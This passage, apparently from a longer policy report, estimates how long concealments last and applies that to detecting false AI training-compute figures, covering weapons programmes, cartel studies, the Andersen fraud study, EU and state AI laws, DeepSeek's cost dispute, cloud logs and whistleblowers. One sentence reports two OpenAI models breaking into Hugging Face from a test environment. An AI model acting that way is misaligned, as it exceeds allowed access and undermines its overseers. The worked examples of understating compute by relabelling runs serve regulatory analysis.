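| Romania's plutonium | Weapons | 1985 | 1992 | 1992 | 6 to 7 | Government disclosure | New government |
| Libya's mustard shells | Weapons | Early 2004 | 2011 | 2011 | 7 to 8 | Government disclosure | New government |
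| Madoff's returns | Finance | Early 1990s | May 2000 | December 2008 | 8 | Accounts | Competitor |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | Weapons | 1982 | Mid-1991 | July 1991 | 9 | Testimony | Defector |
| Iran's Turquzabad warehouse | Weapons | 2009 | By September 2018 | 2025 | 9 | Not published | Government |
| Taiwan's plutonium plant | Weapons | After 1976 promise | January 1988 | – | Up to 11.5 | Testimony | Defector |
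| Iran's uranium import and centrifuge tests | Weapons | 1991 | 2002 to 2003 | October 2003 | 11 to 12 | Physical trace | Inspectors |
| Soviet biological weapons | Weapons | March 1975 | October 1989 | By January 1993, in part | 14.5 | Testimony | Defector |
| Libya's nuclear programme | Weapons | Early 1980s | 2000 to 2003 | December 2003 | 20 | Testimony | Government |
| Southern bluefin tuna | Fishing and whaling | Mid-1980s | 2006 | 2006 | 20 | Accounts | Independent reviewers |
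| Soviet whaling | Fishing and whaling | 1948 | November 1993 | November 1993 | 45 | Government disclosure | New government |

The median is about seven years. The medians below treat a range as its midpoint and "up to" as the full figure.

| Group | Cases | Median years hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 3 | 3.3 |
| Pollution and cars | 3 | 5 |
| Weapons | 11 | 9 |
| Fishing and whaling | 3 | 20 |
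| Accounts that do not add up | 5 | 3.5 |
| Physical trace | 6 | 4 |
| Government disclosure | 3 | 7.5 |
| Testimony | 5 | 11.5 |

These cases are not a random sample. People write about concealments that were large, long or embarrassing, so well-known cases exaggerate how long a typical one lasts. The median fraud in the 2026 fraud examiners' study lasted only 12 months. The table supports at most a ranking of groups by duration, with hidden weapons programmes tending to outlast corporate frauds. Even that ranking is fragile where a group has only three cases. For example, if the whale tags of 1965 count as the first revelation of Soviet whaling, the median for fishing and whaling falls from 20 years to 17.

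Testimony probably ranks as the slowest kind of evidence because four of the five testimony cases are state weapons programmes, whose staff had few safe ways to speak. In the shareholder lawsuits, where employees could call a reporter, the median fraud that employees exposed had lasted only three months longer than the median for the whole sample.

Whether inspectors were already checking a state's account of the kind of weapon or material it was hiding may matter more. They were doing so in four of the weapons cases: North Korea's plutonium, Syria's and Libya's chemical weapons, and Iraq's biological weapons. Those concealments lasted a median of just under three years, compared with 11.5 years for the other seven. Some of that gap comes from the dating rule, because some of the hidden work, including North Korea's plutonium separation, began before the state had to declare it.

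### Secret nuclear plants

Counting every facility of one type is a less selective way to study secrecy. In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) looked for all the plants built between 1939 and 2012 that could enrich uranium or separate plutonium. They searched the records of the 69 countries that had run a research reactor, and accepted a plant only if at least two independent sources described it. They found 241 plants in 31 countries. The version published as Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (2016) has 253.

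Fuhrmann and Tkach classed a plant as covert if the outside world did not know about it when work began. By that definition, 21 of the 31 countries (68%) built at least one covert plant. All 21 arguably had weapons programmes, whereas purely civilian plants tended to be public from the start. The share of plants that were covert could be much lower than 68%, because a country with a dozen plants counts even if only one was covert.

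These figures show that secrecy was common. They don't show how long it lasted, because the data record when each plant was under construction and in operation but not when outsiders found out about it. Much of the secrecy also broke no rules, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only in 1970 and some countries never joined.

Israel is one of those countries. According to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, the United States discovered the nuclear complex at Dimona in late 1960, at least two years after Israel started excavating. Two years would be one of the shorter durations in the table above, but the Wilson Center considers the delay an intelligence breakdown because it protected the project when it was most vulnerable.

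Whether detection comes too late therefore depends on how much time the concealer needs. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* notes that the IAEA's earlier safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared plants, but the weapons programmes behind them all ended or were discovered before they had produced a bomb. Iraq hid its enrichment work for nine years without producing one, but a concealer that needed only one year would have finished before being detected.

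Some plants may still be secret. Fuhrmann and Tkach think any such plants are probably recent and belong to countries already under suspicion, partly because the press has a fairly good record of uncovering secret plants. But that record can include only plants that somebody uncovered.

### The detection rate

The detection rate is the chance per year that someone will find a concealment that is still hidden. Suppose it is 15%. After one year, 85% of concealments remain hidden. After two years, 0.85 × 0.85 or about 72% do, so people have found about 28%. If the yearly chance p stays the same, the share still hidden after t years is

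S(t) = (1 − p)^t

Setting S to one half gives the median, ln 2 / −ln(1 − p), which is about 4.3 years at 15%.

| Yearly chance of detection | Median years hidden | Found within 2 years | Still hidden after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 | 10% | 60% |
| 10% | 6.6 | 19% | 35% |
| 15% | 4.3 | 28% | 20% |
| 25% | 2.4 | 44% | 6% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 75% | 0.1% |

At 15% a year, one concealment in five survives for a decade. A few very long cases are therefore compatible with fairly good detection.

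A concealed activity stays hidden only if every detection channel fails, and when the channels are independent, their chances of failing can be multiplied. If, in any year, there is a 10% chance that an employee talks, an 8% chance that an audit finds a gap and a 5% chance that a satellite image reveals the site, the chance that all three fail is 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.95, or about 79%. The combined detection rate is therefore about 21% a year. Adding the three chances gives 23%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts years in which more than one channel succeeds. The median time to detection falls from 6.6 years with the employee alone to 2.9 years with all three channels.

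This calculation overstates the chance of exposure when the channels depend on one source. Suppose a regulator, a newspaper and a short seller can learn of a fraud only from the same employee, who has a 10% chance of approaching all three in a given year. Each then has a 50% chance, independent of the others, of believing the employee and acting, so each alone has a 5% chance of exposing the fraud that year. Treating these 5% chances as independent would give a combined 14%. But none of the three can act if the employee stays silent, so the combined chance is 10% × (1 − 0.5³), or just under 9%. Adding more channels that rely on this employee could never raise it above 10%. The median time to exposure is therefore 7.6 years, compared with 4.5 under the mistaken calculation.

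The swipe samples that inspectors took at Turquzabad depended on Israel's tip about the site, so the tip and the samples did not give inspectors two independent chances of detection.

### Price-fixing cartels

Much of the research on detection rates concerns price-fixing cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to keep prices high or divide up customers. Like a false report to a regulator, a cartel is illegal, depends on several people's silence and can continue for years. Governments have prosecuted hundreds of cartels.

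Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, studied 184 American cartels from cases the Justice Department brought between 1961 and 1988. They used a birth-and-death model, in which new cartels form at random but at a steady average rate, and each existing cartel has the same chance of ending in any year, regardless of its age. That chance is roughly one divided by the average cartel duration in years. They estimated that a cartel's chance of being indicted was at most 13 to 17% a year.

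Other economists have since made similar estimates for Spain and Peru. *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín, 2019) applied the same model to 70 cases. *Probability of Cartel Detection* (Galano and García Oré, 2026) used a birth-and-death model for Peru, with a midpoint estimate of the probability of detection of 25%.

| Where | Period | Cartels | Estimated yearly rate |
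|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1961–88 | 184 | 13–17% |
| European Union | 1969–2007 | 86 | About 13% |
| More than 20 developing countries | 1995–2013 | More than 200 | 24% |
| Spain | 2011–18 | 70 | 10.7% |
| Peru | Since 1992 | Not stated | 18–31% |

A higher rate does not necessarily mean that a country's officials are better at finding cartels. García-Verdugo and colleagues suggest that Spain's rate is low partly because its sample consists of domestic cartels, while the American and European samples include larger and often international ones.

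The Spanish data also fit the model imperfectly. If every cartel had the same constant chance of ending, the standard deviation of the durations would equal their mean, and the median would be about 69% of the mean. The Spanish mean was 9.4 years, but the standard deviation was 7.6 years and the median was 7.8 years, or 83% of the mean. The durations vary less than a constant rate predicts. One possible reason is that very short cartels leave too little evidence for a prosecution.

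Ormosi's *A tip of the iceberg?* estimates the chance that price fixers are caught without using durations. It applies the method that geneticists used to estimate the number of whales on South Korea's market, based on how often companies convicted of price fixing are convicted again. For the European Union, the estimated chance of being caught was mostly between 10 and 20% a year from 1985 to 2009. Repeat offenders may not represent other price fixers, because officials may watch a convicted company more closely or the company may have learned to hide better.

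Many governments now promise lenient treatment to the first cartel member to confess. In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow studied more than 500 cartels that the American government prosecuted between 1961 and 2013 and found that a stronger amnesty had no significant effect on when cartels broke up. García-Verdugo and colleagues cite another study of American cartels, which concluded that leniency made detection more likely. Both findings could be right if the amnesty mainly attracted confessions from members of cartels that were already collapsing.

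### What discovered cartels reveal about the others

The yearly rates in the table are often quoted as the chance that the authorities will catch a cartel. Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, show that this is a mistake, because a cartel can also collapse by itself, for instance when one member starts undercutting the others. Suppose a cartel has a chance c of collapsing in a given year and a chance d of being discovered. It survives the year only if neither happens, so its chance of ending is

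1 − (1 − c)(1 − d) = c + d − cd

Data on how long cartels lasted can be used to estimate the share that end each year, but not how many of those end because they are detected. If 17% of cartels end each year, the authorities may be discovering all of that 17% or almost none of it. The estimate is therefore only an upper limit on the annual detection rate.

The share of cartels that are never discovered is equally uncertain. If discovery is as likely in the year a cartel collapses as in any other year, and impossible afterwards, that share is 1 − d/(c + d − cd), where c is the yearly chance of collapse and d is the yearly chance of discovery. If the combined chance of either is 17%, durations would look the same whether the chance of discovery was 15% or 5%, but the share never discovered would be about 12% in the first case and 71% in the second.

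According to Harrington and Wei, many researchers have overlooked this, including Harrington in earlier work. One legal scholar wrote that the American authorities detect only 13 to 17% of cartels, which also confuses the chance of detecting a cartel in a given year with the chance of ever detecting it. García-Verdugo and colleagues explain the distinction clearly but at one point still list Harrington and Wei's 17% as a detection rate.

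The mistake affects how large fines should be. To deter a cartel, a fine must be at least the yearly illegal profit divided by the yearly chance of being caught. At Spain's 10.7%, that is about nine times the yearly profit. If half of the endings were really collapses rather than detections, the minimum fine would be nearly nineteen times the yearly profit.

Harrington and Wei also asked whether discovered cartels last for more or less time than the rest. If every cartel has the same c and d, there is no difference on average. Each year the authorities discover the same fraction of the cartels of every age, so the discovered ones are a representative sample and their average duration is correct. Economists had held two opposing views, both wrong under this assumption. Some thought that discovered cartels had shorter lives because discovery ended them. Others thought that they had longer lives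 because short-lived cartels end before anyone notices them.

A bias appears only when cartels differ from one another, and its direction depends on how. Two invented populations show this.

| Population | True average duration | Average among discovered cartels |
|---|---|---|
| All have a 10% chance of collapse; half have a 5% chance of discovery and half 25% | 5.0 years | 4.3 years |
| All have a 10% chance of discovery; half have a 5% chance of collapse and half 25% | 5.0 years | 5.7 years |

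In the first population, most of the cartels in the sample are easy to discover, and discovery ends them early. In the second, unstable cartels often collapse before anyone finds them, so the sample contains too many stable ones.

To see which effect is stronger, Harrington and Wei extended Bryant and Eckard's data to 429 cartels discovered between 1961 and 2004. They based their main estimates on the 224 that formed between 1960 and 1985, which lasted 5.8 years on average, because the 1993 change to the American leniency programme might have altered the rates of collapse and discovery. They started from a wide range of possible values for the average of each rate and for how much it varied between cartels, then gave more weight to the combinations that made the observed durations likely.

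As an estimate for all cartels, the average duration of discovered cartels was at most about 10% too long or 15% too short, but it was unclear which. The true average would then be between 5.3 and 6.8 years, with about 17% of cartels ending each year.

This is reassuring only about the cartels that the model allows for. Harrington and Wei deliberately excluded distributions in which some cartels have almost no chance of either collapsing or being discovered, because the average duration would then be infinite. Such cartels would do the most to make the discovered ones a misleading sample. A state weapons programme with loyal staff and no inspectors might be just as unlikely to collapse or be discovered, so the narrow range for cartels should not be applied to weapons programmes.

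### Concealments that have not surfaced yet

A concealment that began in 2016 can have lasted at most about eleven years so far, and any that will last twenty is still unknown to outsiders. Recent cases as a group therefore look shorter than they will eventually turn out to be. In the table of twenty cases, the seven that began before 1990 had a median duration of 14.5 years, while the five that began after 2010 had a median of 3 years. Better satellites and cheaper sensors may have improved detection, but the pattern would appear even without any improvement.

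The effect can be large. Suppose concealments have begun at a steady pace over the past ten years, and each has a 15% chance of discovery per year. By now, investigators would have found about half of them. A researcher who studied only the discovered cases would find a median duration of two years, less than half the true median of 4.3 years for all concealments.

Harrington and Wei ran into this problem when they tried to repeat their analysis on cartels formed between 1985 and 2004. Their data ended in 2004, so a cartel formed in 2002 could appear only if it had lasted three years or less. They allowed for this in their calculations, but the data were almost useless because nearly every combination of rates fitted them about equally well. To find out why, they removed from their older data the 43 cartels that had lasted more than ten years, and those data became almost useless too. Removing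 103 cartels regardless of duration hardly changed the results. The long-lasting cartels had therefore provided most of the information, and any recent sample lacks them.

Recorded durations can also be too short, whatever the period, because officials usually date a cartel from their earliest evidence or from a date its members agree to in negotiations. The cartel may have started earlier.

### The Arthur Andersen experiment

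We cannot tell from how long detected concealments lasted how many were never detected. One way to estimate this is to compare a group under normal scrutiny with one where scrutiny suddenly became so intense that almost all concealment was exposed. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses Arthur Andersen's clients as the heavily scrutinized group.

Andersen was one of the five biggest American auditing firms and checked the accounts of about a fifth of large listed companies. After the Enron scandal broke in October 2001, all of Andersen's other clients came under suspicion and had to find new auditors. The new auditors had good reason to look for problems, since they might be blamed for any they missed. Journalists and short sellers were also searching these companies for similar fraud. None of the clients could have predicted this, so they had not adjusted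 their behaviour in advance.

Dyck and colleagues took 353 large companies that Andersen had audited in 2001 and 2,404 that it had not. They counted frauds that had begun before 30 November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Their estimate depends on two assumptions:

1. Before the scandal, fraud was equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies.
2. After the scandal, all the fraud at former Andersen clients came out.

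If both are true, the rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients is the true rate of fraud everywhere. The share of fraud that normal scrutiny catches is then

share caught = rate of exposed fraud at other companies / rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

Dyck and colleagues compared former Andersen clients with other companies on four measures of alleged fraud or misreporting. If investigators exposed fraud at 9% of the former Andersen clients and 3% of the other companies, for example, normal scrutiny would be exposing a third of fraud.

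| Measure | Cases exposed | Estimated share caught in normal times |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud that auditors exposed | 21 | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Shareholder class actions | 63 | 47% |
| SEC enforcement releases | 59 | 52% |

The second assumption is more plausible for the first two measures. New auditors were likely to notice false accounts, but shareholders also sue over matters that an auditor would not normally see, such as secret price fixing. Dyck and colleagues therefore used only the first two measures for their best estimate, which is that normal scrutiny catches 33% of corporate fraud (95% confidence interval 24 to 45%). Some fraud at former Andersen clients probably stayed hidden, because about a quarter of the clients kept the same audit partner, who moved to another firm. If so, the true share is lower than the estimate.

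Dyck and colleagues tested the first assumption, that Andersen's clients committed no more fraud than other companies, by comparing the two groups for 1998 to 2000 on eight measures. Four counted exposed misconduct, and four were accounting-based risk scores that do not depend on exposure. Andersen's clients did not look worse on any of them. The assumption may still seem surprising because a court convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, though the Supreme Court later overturned the conviction. The estimate of how much fraud is caught depends heavily on this assumption. If Andersen's clients had committed one and a half times as much fraud as other companies, the same data would mean that normal scrutiny catches half of all fraud, not a third.

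The study counted exposures over only 25 months, and some of the frauds that other companies were hiding at the end of 2003 might have come out later. If so, a third is the share caught in about two years rather than the share ever caught. That would be a detection rate of about 17% a year, close to the upper limit from the American cartel studies.

Dyck and colleagues argue that the scandal did not just bring forward discoveries that would have happened anyway. If it had, former Andersen clients should have had fewer frauds left to expose in the following years. But from 2004 to 2006, former Andersen clients and other companies had about the same rates of exposed fraud. This suggests that most of the fraud that normal scrutiny had missed by 2003 would not have surfaced soon. However, few frauds surface in any two-year period, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference.

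If only a third of frauds are detected, fraud is about three times as common as it appears. Dyck and colleagues estimate that in an average year, 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud and 41% misreport their accounts in ways that go beyond clerical error. Davies and Ormosi reached a similar ratio for cartels by simulation, estimating that undetected cartels do at least twice as much harm as detected ones.

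Smaller companies seem to get away with more fraud. Among listed companies with less than $750 million in assets, an estimated 29% of fraud normally leads to a shareholder lawsuit, compared with 47% among large ones. Dyck and colleagues attribute the gap to lawyers having much less to gain from suing a small company.

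## Detecting a false compute figure from a known AI developer

The corporate fraud studies are a better guide than the nuclear cases to detecting a false compute figure from a known developer. The comparison is imperfect, though, because every listed company has to publish accounts, while most AI laws don't require developers to report a compute figure.

### What developers must report

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document the computing resources used for training (for example, as a number of FLOP), the training time and the energy consumption. They must show this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. The Act also presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is capable enough to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, giving the compute estimate and the method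 behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

The European Commission (2025) describes two exceptions in its guidelines on these duties. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence need not keep the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

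Three American states have laws with a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. None of them requires a compute figure.

| Law | Threshold | Must developers report a compute figure? | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP for the strictest duties | Yes | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | No | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | No, but a state office may add reporting duties | January 2027 |
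| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ | No | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |

The Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is typical. A developer whose model passes the threshold must publish its release date, languages and intended uses. A developer with revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. In these states, a developer could train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, treat it as below the threshold, and publish nothing for anyone to check, all without writing down a false number.

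California's legislators seem to have recognized the problem. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. New York's law could change faster. The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Large developers must file a statement of their owners, addresses and contacts, but the amendment also lets the office that runs the scheme consider further reporting requirements (New York State Senate, 2026), so the office could presumably ask for training compute without a new law.

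Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The disclosure and whistleblower rules take effect in 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors check whether a large developer has followed the rules on safety frameworks and published reports. They may see all the materials they reasonably need, though the developer can require them to read the materials on its premises and can restrict note-taking. An auditor examining one declared model might notice that the developer should have declared a second, but a developer that claims to have no model above the threshold would not have an auditor.

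The EU is therefore the only one of these authorities that could currently receive a false compute figure. Since 2 August 2026, it has had the power to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The first formal requests went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office's evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

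It also depends heavily on what companies volunteer. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### What counts as training

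A developer can understate its total compute without inventing anything, by leaving out part of the work. The developer first trains a modern model on a very large body of text, then improves it with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, often using text generated by other models. Its staff also run many experiments, some of which fail.

The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all the computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines give examples.

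| Work | Does it count in the EU? |
|---|---|
| Training runs that directly change the model | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can download | No |
| Testing the model | No |
| Experiments that help only through what the staff learn from them | No |
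| Training a "parent" model whose outputs teach this one | No |
| Training helper models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The last row settles, at least in the EU, whether a run with repeated calculations used 10²⁵ FLOP or 1.5 × 10²⁵. The American laws are much less specific. They count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", and do not mention synthetic data. An honest developer could therefore calculate different totals for the same model under EU and California law.

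Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the main training run, 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, 1 × 10²⁵ on generating private data and 6 × 10²⁵ on experiments. Its chips have done 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. The EU total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, and the American total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ if generating data does not count. If the developer describes the reinforcement learning as an experiment, the American total falls to 8 × 10²⁵, below the threshold.

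The chips, electricity and model are the same under both descriptions, so anyone challenging the lower figure would have to show what particular runs were for, which requires detailed logs or a witness. The developer could also pass off a dispute over categories as an honest difference of opinion much more easily than it could an unreported data centre.

### Estimates from outside

Outsiders can estimate training compute by multiplying four quantities. In the Commission's notation,

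C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip and U is the share of that speed the chips achieve on average. For 20,000 H100s with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days (7.776 million seconds), the total is

20,000 × 7,776,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose the developer reports half of this, 3.1 × 10²⁵. The Commission allows estimates to be off by 30% of the reported figure, so the lowest figure the developer could honestly report is about 4.7 × 10²⁵. The false figure is well below that, but only someone who knows the true total can tell.

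An outside analyst usually knows each input only roughly. News reports may give the size of a cluster but not the share of it used for one model, and the analyst may also have to guess when training started. Because the inputs are multiplied together, their errors combine as they do in a plutonium balance, except that the calculation uses logarithms. The table compares an outside analyst with an inspector who has the developer's records. The input errors are invented, and the last column assumes that both accept a 5% chance of a false alarm.

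| Who is estimating | Error in chips | Error in time | Error in utilisation | Combined typical error | Chance of noticing a report of half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside analyst | 50% | 40% | 30% | A factor of 1.8 | About one in three |
| Inspector with records | 1% | 5% | 10% | A factor of 1.1 | Almost certain |

The outside analyst would have a 95% chance of noticing only if the developer understated its compute by a factor of about seven or more. For the inspector, a factor of about 1.4 would be enough. The errors invented for this example are not especially pessimistic. Epoch AI, which publishes the best-known compute estimates, expects even those it labels "confident" to be accurate only to within about a factor of three.

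Peak speed can also mislead because it depends on numerical precision. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts operations equally at any precision. Guessing the wrong precision could alone throw off an analyst's compute estimate by up to a factor of two, which is enough to hide the whole understatement.

In this example, the developer would have little reason to lie, because the true and false totals are both above the EU threshold and below the American one, so the same duties would apply. A developer whose true total was 1.5 × 10²⁶ would gain much more from reporting half of it, because it would escape all three American laws. Regulators should therefore probably look most closely at models whose reported totals fall just under a threshold, although an understatement that small is also the hardest to detect from outside.

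The second common method uses the model itself. For many language models,

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Anyone can count the parameters if the developer publishes the model, but the number of tokens usually comes from the developer. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses the limits of both methods, including the difficulty of estimating compute for models with complex designs.

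### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known dispute over a developer's figures concerns the Chinese company DeepSeek. In December 2024, DeepSeek published a technical report that put the cost of training its DeepSeek-V3 model at $5.576 million. It calculated this from 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for China, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The figure seemed extraordinarily low, and when DeepSeek's next model became popular in January 2025, shares in American technology companies fell sharply.

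Critics doubted DeepSeek's reported figure. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Many people took these estimates as evidence that DeepSeek had lied.

But DeepSeek and SemiAnalysis were mostly measuring different things. DeepSeek said in its report that its cost figure covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis was estimating what the whole company had bought over several years. A company can own 50,000 chips and use only about 2,000 of them for its final run.

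Outsiders can check whether DeepSeek's figures fit together. The company said it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token. Six times the product of those numbers gives a training compute of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for the main training stage, so each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion operations per second. That is a believable share of the chip's peak speed, at 35% of the 16-bit peak or about 17% of the 8-bit peak. DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for much of the work.

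This check is limited because DeepSeek reported both the hours and the tokens. If the company had trained on twice as much text for twice as long and halved both figures, they would be just as consistent. Iraq tried something similar when it drafted its account of its growth medium. The published model makes such underreporting somewhat harder, since a developer that claimed implausibly little data for such a capable model would attract questions. But DeepSeek had found ways to train with less compute, and such improvements can look like underreporting until other developers reproduce them.

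DeepSeek's claim was not concealment as defined here, because no law at the time entitled anyone to the figure. Even under the EU's current rules, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is only a third of the threshold for systemic risk. The dispute is still a warning for regulators, because well-informed people argued for a month and could not settle a gap of about a hundredfold between two sums of money. They failed because most of them never agreed on what the sums included.

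### Invoices, power bills and cloud logs

A regulator with legal powers can ask for records that outside analysts never see. In the example, 20,000 chips running for 90 days use 43.2 million chip-hours, for which a cloud company would charge about $86 million at $2 per chip-hour. If the developer reported half as much compute and the same utilisation, an auditor would find about 21.6 million chip-hours, costing about $43 million, missing from the report.

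Electricity use provides a second check on the reported compute. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the run would use about 60 gigawatt-hours. A bill for that amount would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the developer used only 10,000 chips, or ran all 20,000 for only 45 days.

The developer could instead report the number of chips and the training time truthfully but falsely claim that utilisation was 20%. The invoices would then be correct, and the power bill would not disprove the claim, because chips also use a lot of electricity while waiting for data. Large training runs more often achieve between 30 and 50%, so a claim of 20% would be suspicious, but DeepSeek's 17% by the 8-bit measure suggests that it could be true. To disprove it, an investigator would need records of how busy the chips were.

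Cloud companies already hold some of these records. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) reports that these companies know which hardware each customer reserved and for how long. They also monitor energy use and traffic between machines to maintain their equipment, and some log how much of each chip's capacity is in use. They do not collect customers' code or training data, for privacy reasons.

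Seferis and Fist studied developers that split a training run between accounts or cloud companies to keep each part below a reporting threshold, much as some bank customers break a large deposit into small ones. They argue that cloud companies could probably detect this if they verified their customers' identities and shared records of large jobs with each other or a regulator. Fewer than ten companies can host the largest training runs, so few would need to take part. The aim is only to delay a violator. A model whose training had to be spread over three years or more to escape notice would probably be out of date by the time it was ready.

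The method's weak point is information sharing between cloud companies, which Seferis and Fist acknowledge is only partly in place. Without it, no single company can recognise a run that a customer has split between three of them. The method also offers less protection when the developer owns the data centre, because the developer then keeps the logs and has a reason to falsify them. An investigator would have to rely more on records from the chip seller and the electricity company, which the developer cannot alter. UNSCOM similarly asked foreign governments what Iraq had bought.

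Developers with listed shares must also report their spending on equipment and their large purchase commitments to investors. These figures are useful because auditors have checked them and lying about them is a separate offence. But they cover the whole company, and if it spends $40 billion a year on computing, an $86 million training run is only about 0.2% of the total. So filings could expose a developer that hid most of its computing, but not one that understated a single run.

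### Employees who know the total

Employees can reveal what a run was for, which invoices and power bills don't show. Scher (2026) estimates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide are relevant to the most advanced AI development. Far fewer know the total compute used for any one model. They would include the engineers who schedule the cluster, the leaders of the training team, some finance staff and whoever prepares the regulatory filing. Under the leak model described earlier, a group of 50 might keep the true figure secret for decades.

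The new state laws protect only some employees. California's special protections cover those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. The engineer who schedules the chips probably does not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still applies. Illinois uses the same definition. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

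Who receives the report also matters. The Californian and Illinois protections cover reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to act, and Illinois also covers reports to its emergency management agency. Neither state's list includes journalists or outside safety evaluators. The EU's AI Office has a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI developers. It can compare their reports with a compute figure, which the American authorities don't have.

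None of the three state laws offers whistleblowers a reward. Scher suggests copying the SEC, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Such rewards probably bring more employees forward, but California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the same percentages would yield at most $300,000, probably less than a year's pay for a senior engineer at a leading AI company. A percentage of the EU's maximum fine would be much more tempting. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, that fine is €600 million, so a 10% reward would be €60 million.

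Employees also have to consider what happened to colleagues who spoke to outsiders. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the company, an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

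The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

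Neither side has said that the dispute concerned compute figures, and outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company may legitimately dismiss people who mishandle confidential material. Even so, an employee who doubts a compute figure may conclude that talking informally with an outside expert is risky. That would be a loss, because employees often need such a conversation to find out whether what they have seen is a breach.

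### Fewer human witnesses

AI systems are doing more of the work in AI research, and this could reduce the number of people who know a developer's true compute total. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance per year of telling a regulator. With 50 people, the chance that at least one does so is about 39% a year. If AI agents run the cluster and write up the results, and only ten people know, the chance falls to about 10%.

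Scher argues that automation can both hinder and help detection. AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers, but monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. An AI agent that schedules training runs usually leaves a written record of its instructions and actions. If a regulator required developers to keep those records, a manager who wanted to falsify the compute total would have to alter them or give the instructions some other way.

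Developers could also train AI systems to refuse to help with violations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says this is probably feasible for 2024 systems, given a few years of research, but possibly extremely difficult for much more capable ones. However, the developer under suspicion trains the model, so a company prepared to lie to a regulator could remove the refusal. Its staff would have to do that work and might become witnesses to it as well.

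### Checks on a declared cluster

Several proposals would let inspectors check a cluster directly, and the most relevant is compute accounting. The developer keeps a register of what its chips did at all times, and inspectors test whether the entries are true. If they are, the inspectors check whether the remaining unexplained time adds up to enough for a hidden training run.

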